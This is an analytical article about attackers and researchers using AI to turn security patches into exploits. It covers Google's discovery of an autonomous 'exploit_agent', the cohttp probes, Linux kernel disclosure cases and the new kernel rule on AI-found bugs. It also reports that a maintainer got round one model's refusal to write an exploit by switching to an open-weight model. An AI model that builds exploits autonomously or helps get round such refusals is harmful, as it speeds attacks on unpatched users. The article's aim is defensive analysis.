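At least one attacker has built an AI system that turns published fixes into exploits. In November 2026, Google's threat analysts described exploit_agent, a program they had found on an attacker's server. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, identified the vulnerability the patch revealed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Laboratory studies had already shown that models could do most of these steps, but Google hadn't previously seen attackers run the whole sequence without human involvement.

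### What Google found on the server

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the finding in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The attackers' staging server, where they kept their tools and the data they stole from victims, was open to the internet. On it, exploit_agent was connected to several language models, some commercial "frontier" models and some running locally. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed rival attackers' webshells.

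Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but named no group or government (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). One comment was an instruction to enter the models' access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like a note from a chatbot that had helped write the file. Judging by the victims' data, the attackers seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

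Accounts differ on how sharply this departs from what Google said in September. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that Google had not then seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports the narrower claim that Google had not seen fully autonomous exploitation of zero-days. exploit_agent doesn't contradict the narrower claim, because it works from patches and therefore attacks N-days.

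It is much less clear how well the system worked. Neither Otto nor Riley says how many exploits succeeded, or names a website that exploit_agent broke into using a patch. Somebody using the server had certainly broken into something and stolen data, but they could have done so with the password-guessing scripts. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, quotes a comment that calls the system a "pilot", so it may have been a trial.

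Attackers may also run exploits that don't work. After fixes for two flaws in PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did nothing, and AI had probably written them. But an attacker with a long list of websites can tolerate many failures, and exploit_agent tested its drafts by launching them.

Markovic and Riley both say that exploit_agent compared code before and after patch *announcements*. The software's maker had already pointed to a security fix, so exploit_agent didn't have to pick one out of a stream of ordinary commits, as it would with a silent fix. The case is therefore evidence about *E*, the exploit-building time, but provides hardly any about *R*, the recognition time. Adding the recognition step wouldn't be expensive, since Lim's monitor watched ten projects for about $5 a week, but none of these accounts describes an attacker who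 has added it.

### What the known cases leave out

Google came across exploit_agent on an exposed server. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, also came across another attacker's whole operation, because the attacker's AI agent had started a file server in its own home directory. Google says that such agent frameworks currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The known cases are therefore likely to over-represent careless attackers. A careful attacker could download a public repository and study every commit on their own computer, and the project's maintainers would see nothing to distinguish this from any other developer's download.

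The known cases also differ in what the AI was given. The attacker Unit 42 described relied mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, downloaded other people's published exploit code, and tried it. A fix that nobody had yet turned into an exploit would have been of little use to this attacker.

Much of the other activity in Google's report seems to be this simpler sort. Attackers have adopted open-source tools written for penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems. The tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics when a target responds. According to Markovic, the FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. Otto mentions that another, CAIRN, was used in an attack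 on an American aerospace organisation. These cases show that criminals and spies now use AI agents in real attacks, but they don't show that the agents read patches.

Google expects more attackers to use AI on published fixes. According to Riley, Google reasons that pointing a model at N-days may be more efficient than hunting for zero-days, because the material to study for a patched flaw is finite. That fits the laboratory results, in which models did far better with a fix or a description than without one.

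### PaperCut: four days to a mass attack

The same Google report covers two flaws in PaperCut's print management servers. Attackers used them together as zero-days in late August 2026, so the first intruders had no fix to read. After disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day.

Four days after disclosure, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning and attacks, was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. At one of them, the attackers took control of the Windows network within minutes of first getting in. They are thought to have built their exploits with language models.

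If that is right, this group took at most four days to recognize the security fix and build an exploit. A customer who updated on the third day would have escaped this campaign, though not the earlier attackers. Updating quickly is therefore worthwhile even after a flaw has been exploited as a zero-day, because the later wave of attacks may be much larger.

The timing doesn't prove that AI was responsible. Skilled people have worked faster, especially when they had an exploit to copy, as they did with TeamCity in 2024. The PaperCut attackers could also have learned from the zero-day attacks already under way. The researchers' one-day exploits are firmer evidence of what models can do with a disclosed flaw, since the researchers know which tools they used. Because the flaws had been announced publicly, we can't tell from this case how long a vague release note would have delayed the second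 group. It would not have hindered the first group, and it would have left customers unaware that they were under attack.

### cohttp: probes after ten minutes

A smaller case from the same month is more relevant to quiet fixes. Cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to serve web pages, had a path traversal flaw that let outsiders read files outside a website's public folder. The library removed instructions to move to a higher folder before it had fully decoded the address, so an encoded instruction got through.

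In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026), a maintainer of cohttp, describes responding to a flaw that Sapphire Livingstone reported privately. The flaw had been found with Claude Fable, an Anthropic model. Before studying the proposed patch in detail, Madhavapeddy asked an AI agent to check the affected code for problems with how it cleaned up paths. The agent found several related flaws and, in under a minute, built an exploit that worked on a local test server.

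After talking with the reporter, Madhavapeddy "quietly" opened the fix as a public pull request so that more people could review the proposed change. About ten minutes later, Madhavapeddy's own website was receiving requests that contained encoded traversal sequences, which the fix was meant to stop. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated tools were monitoring public repositories, and thought ten minutes was slow for an attacker who could build the exploit in one minute.

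Sources disagree about when the update was released. Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff*, puts the release on 28 August, two weeks after the fix became public. Madhavapeddy's post, dated 22 August, says the release came out "today". The project's own advisory, OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), gives 20 August, and its database entry has the same publication date. The advisory is the best record of the three, and by its date users waited six days for the update after the fix became public.

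| August 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The report reaches OCaml's security team |
| 14 | The fix becomes public; probes follow about ten minutes later |
| 20 | Version 6.3.0 comes out with the fix |
| 22 | Madhavapeddy publishes the account |
| 29 | The flaw receives a public CVE record |

For some users it was longer. The release announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, asked everyone to upgrade as soon as possible, but sites that use parts of a page's address to decide who may see it also had to add a new function to their own code. The maintainers left this function off by default because existing programs might depend on the old behaviour. The CVE record in OSV's *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) appeared nine days after the release. At that point, Debian's *CVE-2026-82481* still listed the cohttp package as vulnerable in every version of the Linux distribution that it covered.

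### Did the fix cause the probes?

Path traversal is one of the oldest attacks on web servers, and automated scanners try it on all kinds of sites, including many that don't use OCaml. Some of this traffic would have reached Madhavapeddy's website even without the fix. Whether ten minutes is suspicious depends on how often such requests arrived before the fix.

If such probes arrive at random, on average once every *m* minutes, the chance of seeing at least one within *t* minutes of any event is

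1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>.

| Usual rate of such probes | Chance of one within 10 minutes | Chance of one within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One a day | 0.7% | 4% |
| One an hour | 15% | 63% |
| Six an hour | 63% | Almost certain |

Madhavapeddy's timeline doesn't include the usual rate of probes, so the ten-minute gap can't show whether the timing was a coincidence. Coincidence is a poor explanation if probes usually arrive once a day, but at six an hour, one would arrive every ten minutes on average. The table includes an hour column because nobody chose ten minutes in advance, and a probe after 40 minutes would probably have seemed alarming too. Seeing several probes doesn't strengthen the case, since a single scanner usually sends many requests in a row. Someone who has just repaired a traversal flaw is also more likely to notice traversal requests in the logs.

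Madhavapeddy's reading has some merit, because an attacker who had just read the fix would need a live target, and the maintainer's own website is an obvious guess. Comparing sites could test this. If several sites that run cohttp saw a jump in these requests shortly after 14 August, while similar sites without it saw none, the fix would be the likely cause.

Even then, the probes wouldn't show that AI had read the fix. A short script could watch for new pull requests that mention paths and send a standard set of traversal requests to the project's websites. The advisory also doesn't record a successful attack. The case is at best suggestive evidence that attackers are reading quiet fixes within minutes.

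### Is a rumour enough?

The other half of Madhavapeddy's account is stronger because it is firsthand. Madhavapeddy watched an agent produce a working exploit from a rough idea of what was wrong, and concludes that a question on a mailing list or an odd commit in a forgotten branch could now be enough to start someone else's agent searching. Madhavapeddy also concludes that keeping details secret under an embargo no longer protects users.

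However, the hint was more specific than a typical rumour. Madhavapeddy told the agent which code was affected and the general type of mistake. An outsider who heard only that cohttp had a security problem would have had more to search. The flaw was also an easy one, in a part of the program where people have made the same mistake for decades, and the agent could test its exploit on a server that Madhavapeddy controlled.

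Models are less likely to succeed on harder flaws. In laboratory tests, they failed on many flaws even when given the fix, which contains more information than a rumour would.

Still, a public commit always reveals more than a rumour, because it shows exactly which lines changed. If a vague hint is enough to find a flaw, then fixing the flaw publicly with a vague commit message can't keep it hidden. This is probably the case now for simple flaws in web software.

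The case is a weaker argument against embargoes. The cohttp flaw was private for only three days, from the report to the pull request, and the probes came after the fix was public. Nothing suggests that an outsider knew about it before then, but Madhavapeddy's experiment shows how little information would have had to leak.

### What does a time to exploit of minus seven days mean?

Madhavapeddy also cites a statistic that often appears in arguments about AI and patches. Mandiant calculates a mean time to exploit: the average number of days between the release of a patch and the first known exploitation of the flaw. It was about 63 days in 2018–19, passed zero in 2024, and stood at minus seven days in *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report. (Cornelißen credits the series to the security company VulnCheck.)

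A negative average time from patch to exploitation comes from flaws, mostly zero-days, that attackers exploited before the patch was released. Attackers can't make the average negative by reading patches faster, because a flaw they learn of from a released patch can only add zero or a positive number.

Let *z* be the share of exploited flaws that attackers used before the patch, *a* the average number of days by which they were early, and *n* the average delay after the patch for the rest. Then

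mean time to exploit = (1 − *z*)*n* − *za*.

The years in this table are invented.

| Year | Exploited before the patch (*z*) | Days early (*a*) | Days after the patch for the rest (*n*) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| More zero-days | 54% | 30 | 20 | −7 |
| Instant patch-reading | 20% | 30 | 0 | −6 |

In the second year, the average drops by 17 days although nobody reads patches any faster. In the third, attackers exploit every patched flaw on the day its fix is released, and the average is almost the same as in the second. An average of minus seven days could come from either situation, but it does show that many attackers don't wait for a fix.

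These statistics count from the day users can get the patch, but an open-source fix may have been public for days or weeks by then. If somebody had read the cohttp fix on 14 August and attacked a website on the 15th, the attack would have counted as minus five days, as though the attacker had found the flaw without seeing the fix. Some apparent zero-days could therefore be attacks by people who read the commits. Identifying them would require the dates of both the public commit and the release for each flaw.

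An average over N-days alone or individual cases with known dates would be more useful here. Madhavapeddy mentions two such cases from 2026. The first attempt to exploit a flaw in marimo, a notebook program for Python, came nine hours after the advisory, although no proof of concept was public. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, it took 20 hours. Both times are measured from an advisory, so they show how fast attackers act on an announced flaw. They also may not be typical, because people tend to pass on the fastest examples.

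Google's counts also suggest that zero-days are increasing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Markovic reports that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. If both grew at about the same rate, the chance that attackers exploit any given disclosed flaw may not have changed much, even though defenders have far more flaws to deal with.

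Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. One month is weak evidence of a trend, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI. But in May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A criminal group had planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. If attackers find more flaws this way, fewer of their attacks will depend on fixes, whether silent or announced.

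### Who gets to use the models?

Madhavapeddy, one of the people responsible for repairing the flaw, first asked Claude Fable to build the exploit. That model had already been used to find the flaw, but it refused because of its security restrictions. Anthropic relaxes these for organisations in a programme called Glasswing, which Madhavapeddy wasn't part of. Madhavapeddy then used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which built the exploit without refusing.

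Cornelißen concludes that such safeguards hinder maintainers first, while attackers switch to a model without them. But Madhavapeddy switched just as easily and lost little time. The attackers that Unit 42 observed also used a DeepSeek model, and exploit_agent could use both frontier and local models. For a flaw as simple as cohttp's, a refusal seems to make little difference to anyone willing to try a second model.

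Restricting access to the strongest models matters more for difficult flaws, where models differ widely, as they did in Anthropic's Windows test. A maintainer who is refused the strongest model may miss flaws that an approved researcher, or an attacker with a comparable model, would find. The restriction also keeps that ability from most attackers until open-weight models catch up, which may take only a few months.

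Better access wouldn't remove the maintainers' main difficulty. Madhavapeddy reports an "unsustainable surge of activity" since Fable came out, much of it apparently machine-generated, and points out that writing a patch that breaks nothing else takes more work than writing an exploit. Pesoli and colleagues, in a May 2026 paper that Madhavapeddy quotes, also identify repair as the bottleneck. The exploit for cohttp took less than a minute to build, while the maintainers took nine days to go from the report to a release.

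## What happened to quiet fixes in the Linux kernel in 2026?

Between 29 April and 14 May 2026, three serious flaws in the Linux kernel became public along with working exploits: Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and CVE-2026-46333. Each let someone with an ordinary account on a computer take full control of it. In each case, the kernel's developers had published a fix before most distributions offered an update. Copy Fail's fix had been public for four weeks when the company that found the flaw revealed what the fix was for. Outsiders worked out what the other two fixes were for, in one case within a day.

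### Copy Fail: four quiet weeks

Xint, an AI tool made by the security company Theori, found a flaw in code that had been in mainstream Linux kernels since 2017. Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March, according to CyberScoop. The fix entered the main tree on 1 April. On 29 April Theori announced the flaw, by then numbered CVE-2026-31431, under the nickname Copy Fail, with a website and a working exploit.

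The security team had been told how serious copyfail was. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Gentoo developer James (2026) quoted Brian Pak of Xint, who said the original report had included a fully working exploit. Pak added that Xint had since learned that such details don't automatically reach distributions and that kernel commit messages are usually minimal.

In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Kroah-Hartman (writing as Greg KH, 2026) said he didn't remember what the report had contained, because hundreds if not thousands of others had arrived since. He explained that the team's job ends once a bug is fixed and merged into Torvalds's tree: "We do not do 'announcements' of anything to anyone". The team has worked this way almost since it started in 2005, apart from a period many years ago when it tried to cooperate with the distributions' private mailing list.

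Accounts differ on whether the distributions were ready. CyberScoop reported that the major ones had issued patches before the announcement, but LWN reported that they had no update ready. LWN's account fits better with what Pak and Kroah-Hartman said about details not being passed on. A commenter in *Dirtyfrag*, a Hacker News discussion started by flipped, said Amazon released Copy Fail patches for its own Linux systems only about a week after the announcement.

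The silence may have added up to 28 days to *R*, the recognition time. That helps only users who update during those 28 days. People who built their kernels from the newest main tree got the fix. Most users depend on a distribution, though, and the distributions had no sign that this commit was more urgent than the thousands around it, so the delay only postponed the danger for their users.

Four weeks would probably have been enough to prepare, going by Torvalds's 2008 estimate of at least a week or two. Under the Linux kernel documentation, it is up to the person who reported a flaw to contact linux-distros, the distributions' private mailing list, once the maintainers have accepted a fix. Pak's remark suggests that Xint had expected the kernel team to pass on the details.

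It isn't known whether any attacker recognised the fix in April. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May, two days after the announcement. The attackers may have used Theori's published exploit, but the date doesn't rule out earlier, undetected attacks.

### Dirty Frag: a public patch with a secret meaning

On the day Theori announced Copy Fail, the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that fixing it wasn't enough, because other parts of the kernel had similar flaws. All of them let an ordinary user alter the kernel's in-memory copy of a file the user was only allowed to read. Kim had found one such flaw in RxRPC, a protocol used by a distributed file system, and another in ESP, part of the IPsec system for encrypting network traffic. The two flaws together became known as Dirty Frag.

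Kim reported both flaws privately, with exploits, but also posted patches to netdev, the public mailing list for Linux networking. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat explain in *Dirty Frag* that fixes to this part of the kernel must go through public review, and that reviewers need a description of the bug to judge whether the fix is right. The messages on the list therefore named the affected functions and described the mistake. Only the fact that the mistake let an ordinary user take over the machine was kept secret.

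| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April | Kim reports the RxRPC flaw privately and posts a patch publicly |
| 30 April | Kim does the same for the ESP flaw; nine hours later Kuan-Ting Chen reports the ESP flaw independently |
| 4 May | Chen posts the approach to the ESP fix that developers later adopt |
| 5 May | Date of the ESP fix, according to Kim |
| 7 May | Kim tells the distributions, under an embargo until 12 May; an outsider publishes an exploit for the ESP flaw; Kim publishes everything |
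| 8 May | The ESP fix reaches the main tree; the RxRPC flaw still has no merged fix |

Kim first contacted the distributions on 7 May, as Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) also reported. The patches had therefore been public for a week before the embargo began, and the embargo lasted less than a day.

### Who recognised the fix?

The outsider, SiCk (2026), explained in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that Brad Spengler, who had accused the kernel developers of a cover-up in 2008, had publicly said that the ESP commit fixed the same class of bug as Copy Fail. SiCk then read the commit, saw that it closed a way to take over a machine, and wrote an exploit. SiCk hadn't known about the embargo and apologised to Kim. James thanked SiCk for correcting the record and thought the episode showed how quickly people were turning fixes into exploits.

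SiCk, who also goes by Trevor, told iTnews that no AI was used to discover the vulnerability and that "anyone can read code commits" (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). That statement doesn't cover whether AI helped write the exploit, and there is no record of how Spengler picked out the commit. Still, the best-documented failure of a quiet kernel fix in 2026 seems to have come from two people reading code.

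Copy Fail had been public for eight days, so anyone who followed kernel security knew what sort of mistake to look for. If Kim's date for the ESP commit is right, SiCk had at most two days with it, although the first version of the patch had been on the mailing list for a week. The contrast with Copy Fail's four quiet weeks can't be attributed to AI, because the same experts might have needed much longer without a recent example to compare the commit with.

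### Was it right to publish everything?

Kim and the distributions had agreed in advance that if a third party published an exploit during the embargo, Kim would publish too. Laovakul and Pawanawiwat defend this, arguing that defenders are better off with one authoritative account than with partial reconstructions. They think the embargo had really protected only Kim's exploit code, since anyone reading the mailing list could work out the vulnerability, and that protecting the code mattered less once someone else had written an exploit.

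One Hacker News reader objected that going from a private report to a how-to guide in about a week didn't look responsible. Others replied that administrators need an exploit to check whether their temporary protections work, and that one was already circulating.

The defence is stronger for Dirty Frag's ESP flaw than for its RxRPC flaw. SiCk's exploit covered only ESP. Kim's publication added a working attack through RxRPC, which no kernel tree had fixed. Someone could have built an exploit from Kim's public RxRPC patch, as SiCk had done for ESP, but nobody is known to have done so by 7 May. AlmaLinux had updated kernels that day, while Ubuntu, Red Hat, SUSE and Debian were still preparing theirs. Until updates were available, administrators could turn off the affected parts of the kernel, but this broke IPsec for anyone who relied on it.

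### Fragnesia: a hole opened by the repair

On 13 May a group called V12 Security published an exploit for another flaw of this kind, Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300). Schaumann (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, quoted Kim's analysis that the Dirty Frag fix of 5 May had accidentally opened this path, and that the hole had therefore existed for only about nine days. V12 claimed that Fragnesia affected every version that Dirty Frag did, and Schaumann asked which account was correct. If Kim was right, the people exposed to Fragnesia were those who had installed the Dirty Frag fix quickly.

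V12 seems to have put its code on GitHub without warning the kernel developers or the distributions. Schaumann accepted that embargoes were becoming much less useful, but he strongly objected to this "drop it while it's hot" approach, which looked like advertising for an AI service that finds vulnerabilities.

Four more variants became public between 13 and 15 May, and AI helped find at least one of them. According to Solar Designer (2026) in *Linux kernel*, Sultan Alsawaf, a colleague at the company CIQ, used Claude Opus 4.6 to find the variant and generate an exploit. Alsawaf said the model had its "hands tied", because CIQ didn't yet have the special access that lifts the model's restrictions on cybersecurity work. V12 published the last of the four a day after Alsawaf's. Solar Designer suspected that V12 had worked from Alsawaf's public message, but V12 didn't reply when asked.

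A patch for all four was in the networking tree by 21 May. Kim expected more variants as long as ESP kept modifying data in place, and advised administrators to leave their temporary protections on. By this stage, vague commit messages could hide very little, since people already knew which code to search and what mistake to look for.

### The fix that outsiders explained within hours

The third flaw, CVE-2026-46333, was in the check that decides whether one running program may inspect another. The security company Qualys reported it privately on 11 May, and the fix became public on 14 May. According to Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026), Spengler published a brief analysis the same day, and SiCk then published two exploits. Qualys contacted linux-distros that day, but its moderators told Qualys to post publicly instead because there was no longer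 anything to keep secret.

Torvalds had written the fix, and its title described only "slightly saner" logic in one function. James (2026), in *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function*, warned that the flaw was broader than the fix's title and contents suggested, and that restrictions on ptrace, a debugging facility, wouldn't help. Qualys' *CVE-2026-46333* (2026) later recommended one such restriction, which did block the public exploits. The bland title hadn't stopped Spengler, but the people trying to protect systems had to work out the flaw's scope in a hurry.

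Someone in Spengler's discussion also noticed that Jann Horn had proposed a patch for the same problem on a public mailing list in October 2020. The flaw remained unfixed for another five and a half years. Nobody has reported that attackers saw the proposal and understood it.

| | Copy Fail | Dirty Frag (ESP flaw) | CVE-2026-46333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | 23 March | 30 April | 11 May |
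| Fix first public | 1 April | 30 April (patch), 5 May (commit) | 14 May |
| Linux-distros told | No sign of it before the announcement | 7 May | 14 May |
| Exploit public | 29 April | 7 May | 14 May |
| Who published it first | The company that found the flaw | An outsider who read the fix | An outsider who read the fix |

This is probably the fix Torvalds described at the Open Source Summit in Minneapolis. *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes him as saying that "last week, we fixed the bug" and that a blog post explained its implications within three hours. *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* (Brockmeier, 2026) dates the conversation to 20 May, so 14 May fell in the previous week. The match isn't perfect, because Torvalds mentioned a blog post and Spengler published his analysis on X.

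Torvalds said that until recently, the kernel community would quietly tell distributions to upgrade without describing the flaw, and "most of the time, nobody would figure out what happened." This seems to conflict with Kroah-Hartman's statement that the security team announces nothing to anyone. Individual developers may have been telling distributions themselves, though evidently nobody did so for Copy Fail.

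Neither Qualys nor James mentions AI in connection with the exploits, although Vaughan-Nichols presents the three-hour blog post as an example of AI-accelerated analysis. Torvalds's own explanation, as quoted, was that "security people love getting attention". As with Dirty Frag, Spengler drew attention to the fix and SiCk built on it. Two people who watch kernel commits closely can recognize a security fix despite a vague message and without AI, at least when the flaw is serious enough to interest them.

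These cases can't show how often quiet fixes fail, because a fix that nobody recognises doesn't produce a blog post. Kroah-Hartman told Vaughan-Nichols that the developers fix bugs like these every day. He considered the recent ones "very minor" because few systems now have untrusted users. Qualys disagreed, because an attacker who steals one employee's login or gets into one low-privilege service can use such a flaw to take over the whole machine.

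### A new rule for bugs found with AI

Meanwhile, the kernel's developers were changing how they handle reports. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the stable kernels, said in March that the private security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, a more than tenfold increase from two or three a week two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. Most of the reports were sound. Kroah-Hartman, quoted by Willison (2026), said that AI-written reports had been obviously wrong until about a month before, when "the world switched" and they became real.

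On 3 May Tarreau proposed new wording for the documentation to separate security bugs from ordinary ones. Three days later, Torvalds suggested going further, with a rule that any security bug found by AI is public. He argued that if somebody finds a bug with more or less standard AI tools, it isn't secret, so there is no reason to handle it on a private list where fewer people can help.

In *Documentation*, Tarreau (2026) replied that this was "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools himself and knew that results depended on how a person worked with them, and even more on luck. A researcher who had put in a lot of work might have found something nobody else would. He wanted to allow for that case but didn't know how to word it, since most reporters believed they had done something exceptional.

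Jonathan Corbet accepted the documentation changes on 12 May. Torvalds drew attention to them a few days later when he announced a test version of Linux 7.1. In the announcement, reproduced in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), he called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same things with the same tools.

Under the kernel documentation as of 10 June 2026, anyone who used AI to identify a bug "must treat it as public". The stated reason was that several researchers kept finding the same bugs this way at once, often on the same day. The rule didn't include Tarreau's exception, and it explicitly applied even when a reporter had valid reasons to think the bug wasn't public.

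The reporter must not publish a reproducer (code that triggers the bug) and should only mention that one exists, so that maintainers can ask for it. The security team also keeps the reports and exploits it receives confidential forever, even after an embargo ends.

For a bug that isn't public, a reporter or an affected company can ask the team to hold a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, while others test it and prepare to release it. Developers release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. Because the rule treats bugs found with AI as public, their fixes don't qualify for the delay.

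Under this rule, Xint's report on Copy Fail would have counted as public from 23 March. Both distributions and attackers could have read it nine days before the fix was merged and five weeks before the announcement. Whether that would have been better depends on how many attackers already knew about the flaw or could easily have found it.

### Does publicity widen the audience?

Joshua Peisach raised this objection on the kernel mailing list on 8 May. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, accepted that anyone could in theory find a bug that AI had found, but pointed out that somebody still has to look for it. Announcing the bug alerts many people to it who would never have looked. Peisach compared such a bug to a needle in a haystack and asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a program has a finite number of bugs.

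Tarreau answered that the security list had received about one duplicate a day the week before, with some bugs reported three times. He had also asked a model running on his own computer to search the networking code for a certain class of bug, and it had found one of the recently published bugs without a hint. He thought that a bug found by AI was likely to be found by somebody else too, and that criminals were probably using such bugs already, though he gave no evidence that they were. On making the rule temporary, he said the developers regularly updated the documentation as circumstances changed.

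Duplicates are the best evidence for the rule, but they don't prove that every AI-found bug is common knowledge. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Vaughan-Nichols that roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates. If a share *d* of reports repeat an earlier one, the share of distinct bugs with more than one reporter is at most

*d* / (1 − *d*).

If 30% of reports are duplicates, 100 reports would describe 70 different bugs. At most 30 of those bugs (43%) would have a second reporter, and at least 40 would have only one. The 30% figure covers all reports, and the share of duplicates may be higher among those made with AI.

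Duplicate reports could understate or overstate how many people knew about a bug before it was fixed. Attackers don't send reports, so a bug with one known finder may have others. But Torvalds complained that maintainers kept having to tell people that a bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier, and reports that late don't show that anyone else knew about the bug before the fix. The strongest evidence comes from cases like the ESP flaw, which Chen reported nine hours after Kim, while it was still unfixed.

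Kroah-Hartman also argued, in a message quoted by Peisach, that modern models feed their output back into later versions, which makes the data "totally public". This argument is less convincing because, as the developer Greg Dahlman told iTnews, embargoes last 14 days at most, far less than the time needed to train a new model. A model is therefore unlikely to reveal an embargoed bug to someone else before the embargo ends.

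That leaves keeping the reproducer private as the main protection for a bug reported in public before it has a fix. Tarreau expected this to slow down script kiddies, who in his view do the most damage. Torvalds had the same people in mind in 2008, and he still asks researchers not to publish exploits. But the documentation itself says that AI tools can often generate a reproducer, and that reporters should doubt any finding for which their tool can't. An attacker who reads the public report can ask a similar tool to write the reproducer. In Pu and colleagues' study, models cheaply produced code that crashed the kernel, but they had the fix to work from, and a public report may not include one.

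The rule is easier to justify as a way of getting bugs fixed. Maintainers lose time to duplicate reports, partly because reporters can't see one another's messages on a private list. A public report shows the next person that the bug has already been reported. This doesn't show that users are safer while the bug is open, and the developers who argued for the rule offered no measurements of that.

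### Tarreau's alternative: say little and release quickly

Tarreau has largely given up embargoes in his own work. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message of 29 April (Tarreau, 2026), he wrote, "I just remove unneeded details from commit messages", and said he then merges the fix and issues a release. He argued that embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem while the developers wait. He didn't think finding it took a strong model, since a determined person could run a small one several times and help it dig further.

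His method keeps the vague message but relies on it much less. A developer who merges and releases a fix together leaves attackers little time to read the code before users can install the fix. Suppose attackers need one day to recognise a quiet fix and another to build an exploit. A user who installs the release within two days is safe, but one who waits two weeks for a distribution to package it is exposed for 12 days, even though the developer did everything right.

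That second user is typical of kernel users. A project that ships directly to its users can follow all of Tarreau's method, but kernel developers control only the first part, and distributions and device makers control the rest. The fix for Copy Fail had a minimal message and was merged promptly, but it was not released promptly to most users, and for them the minimal message probably did harm.

Demi Marie Obenour asked whether some projects would drop releases and have everyone run the latest development code, which would close the gap. Tarreau thought that would create more problems than it solved. Separate stable versions let developers take risks in the development branch, and without them every change would have to be safe enough for all users at once.

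## Would a private fix and a coordinated release protect users better?

Tarreau narrows the gap between a public fix and an installable update by releasing quickly. Developers can also close the gap by keeping the code private until the updates are ready. In a fully coordinated release, they write and test the fix in private, the distributions build packages from it, and everyone publishes the fix, the packages and the advisory together on an agreed day.

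Suppose distributions need seven days to prepare a package, a user installs it two days after it appears, and an attacker needs one day to recognise the fix and another to build an exploit. If the code becomes public first, the user updates on day 9 and is exposed for seven days. If the code stays private until the packages are ready, the exploit is ready two days after publication, just as the user updates, so the user is not exposed. A user who takes two weeks to install the package is still exposed for 12 days, because coordination removes only the distributions' delay.

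This argument is stronger when attackers can build exploits quickly. Douglas Bagnall, who works on the file-sharing software Samba, pointed out in May 2026 that language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. Bagnall concluded that simultaneous patching matters more than before, at least against opportunistic attackers with little skill. The advisory can also be frank, because the flaw is no longer secret.

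An embargo is worse for people who take fixes straight from the source code. Anyone who built the newest kernel in April had the Copy Fail fix weeks before the distributions shipped it, but with the fix held back, they would have had to wait too.

### How the linux-distros list works

Linux distributions coordinate through linux-distros, a private, encrypted mailing list. According to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, the list has 20 members, including Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu, Amazon and Microsoft's Linux group, but not Android.

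Anyone who reports a flaw to the list must propose a publication date no more than 14 days away. Openwall, the security project behind the list, prefers less than seven days and considers one day a reasonable minimum, though a few hours' notice may help in extreme cases. Members may use the information only to fix the flaw for their own users, apart from rare emergency changes to their most essential systems. They may not tell their customers or the rest of their company, and they may not ship an undocumented fix early, which would let outsiders compare the new package with the old one.

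When the embargo ends, the reporter must describe the flaw on oss-security, a public mailing list, in enough detail for everyone else to fix it. The reporter can hold back an exploit a little longer, and Openwall encourages publishing it within 30 days.

If a fix is already in a public repository, Openwall normally treats the flaw as public and sends the reporter to oss-security instead of the list. It makes occasional exceptions for silent fixes, which don't look like security fixes, and has done so for recent Linux kernel flaws and for less serious flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The list's members may therefore coordinate packages for kernel fixes that attackers can already read, as they did with Dirty Frag.

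An embargo also gives members time to look for variants before attackers can read the fix. Openwall expects them to check for related flaws in the same program and in other programs that copied its code. Ubuntu has taken main responsibility for both checks.

The short time limit depends on members releasing fixes quickly. To join, a distribution must show that for at least a year it has released fixes within ten days of publication. Openwall reasons that if a distribution takes much longer than that, a week or two of warning wouldn't help its users much.

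### What private fixing costs in testing

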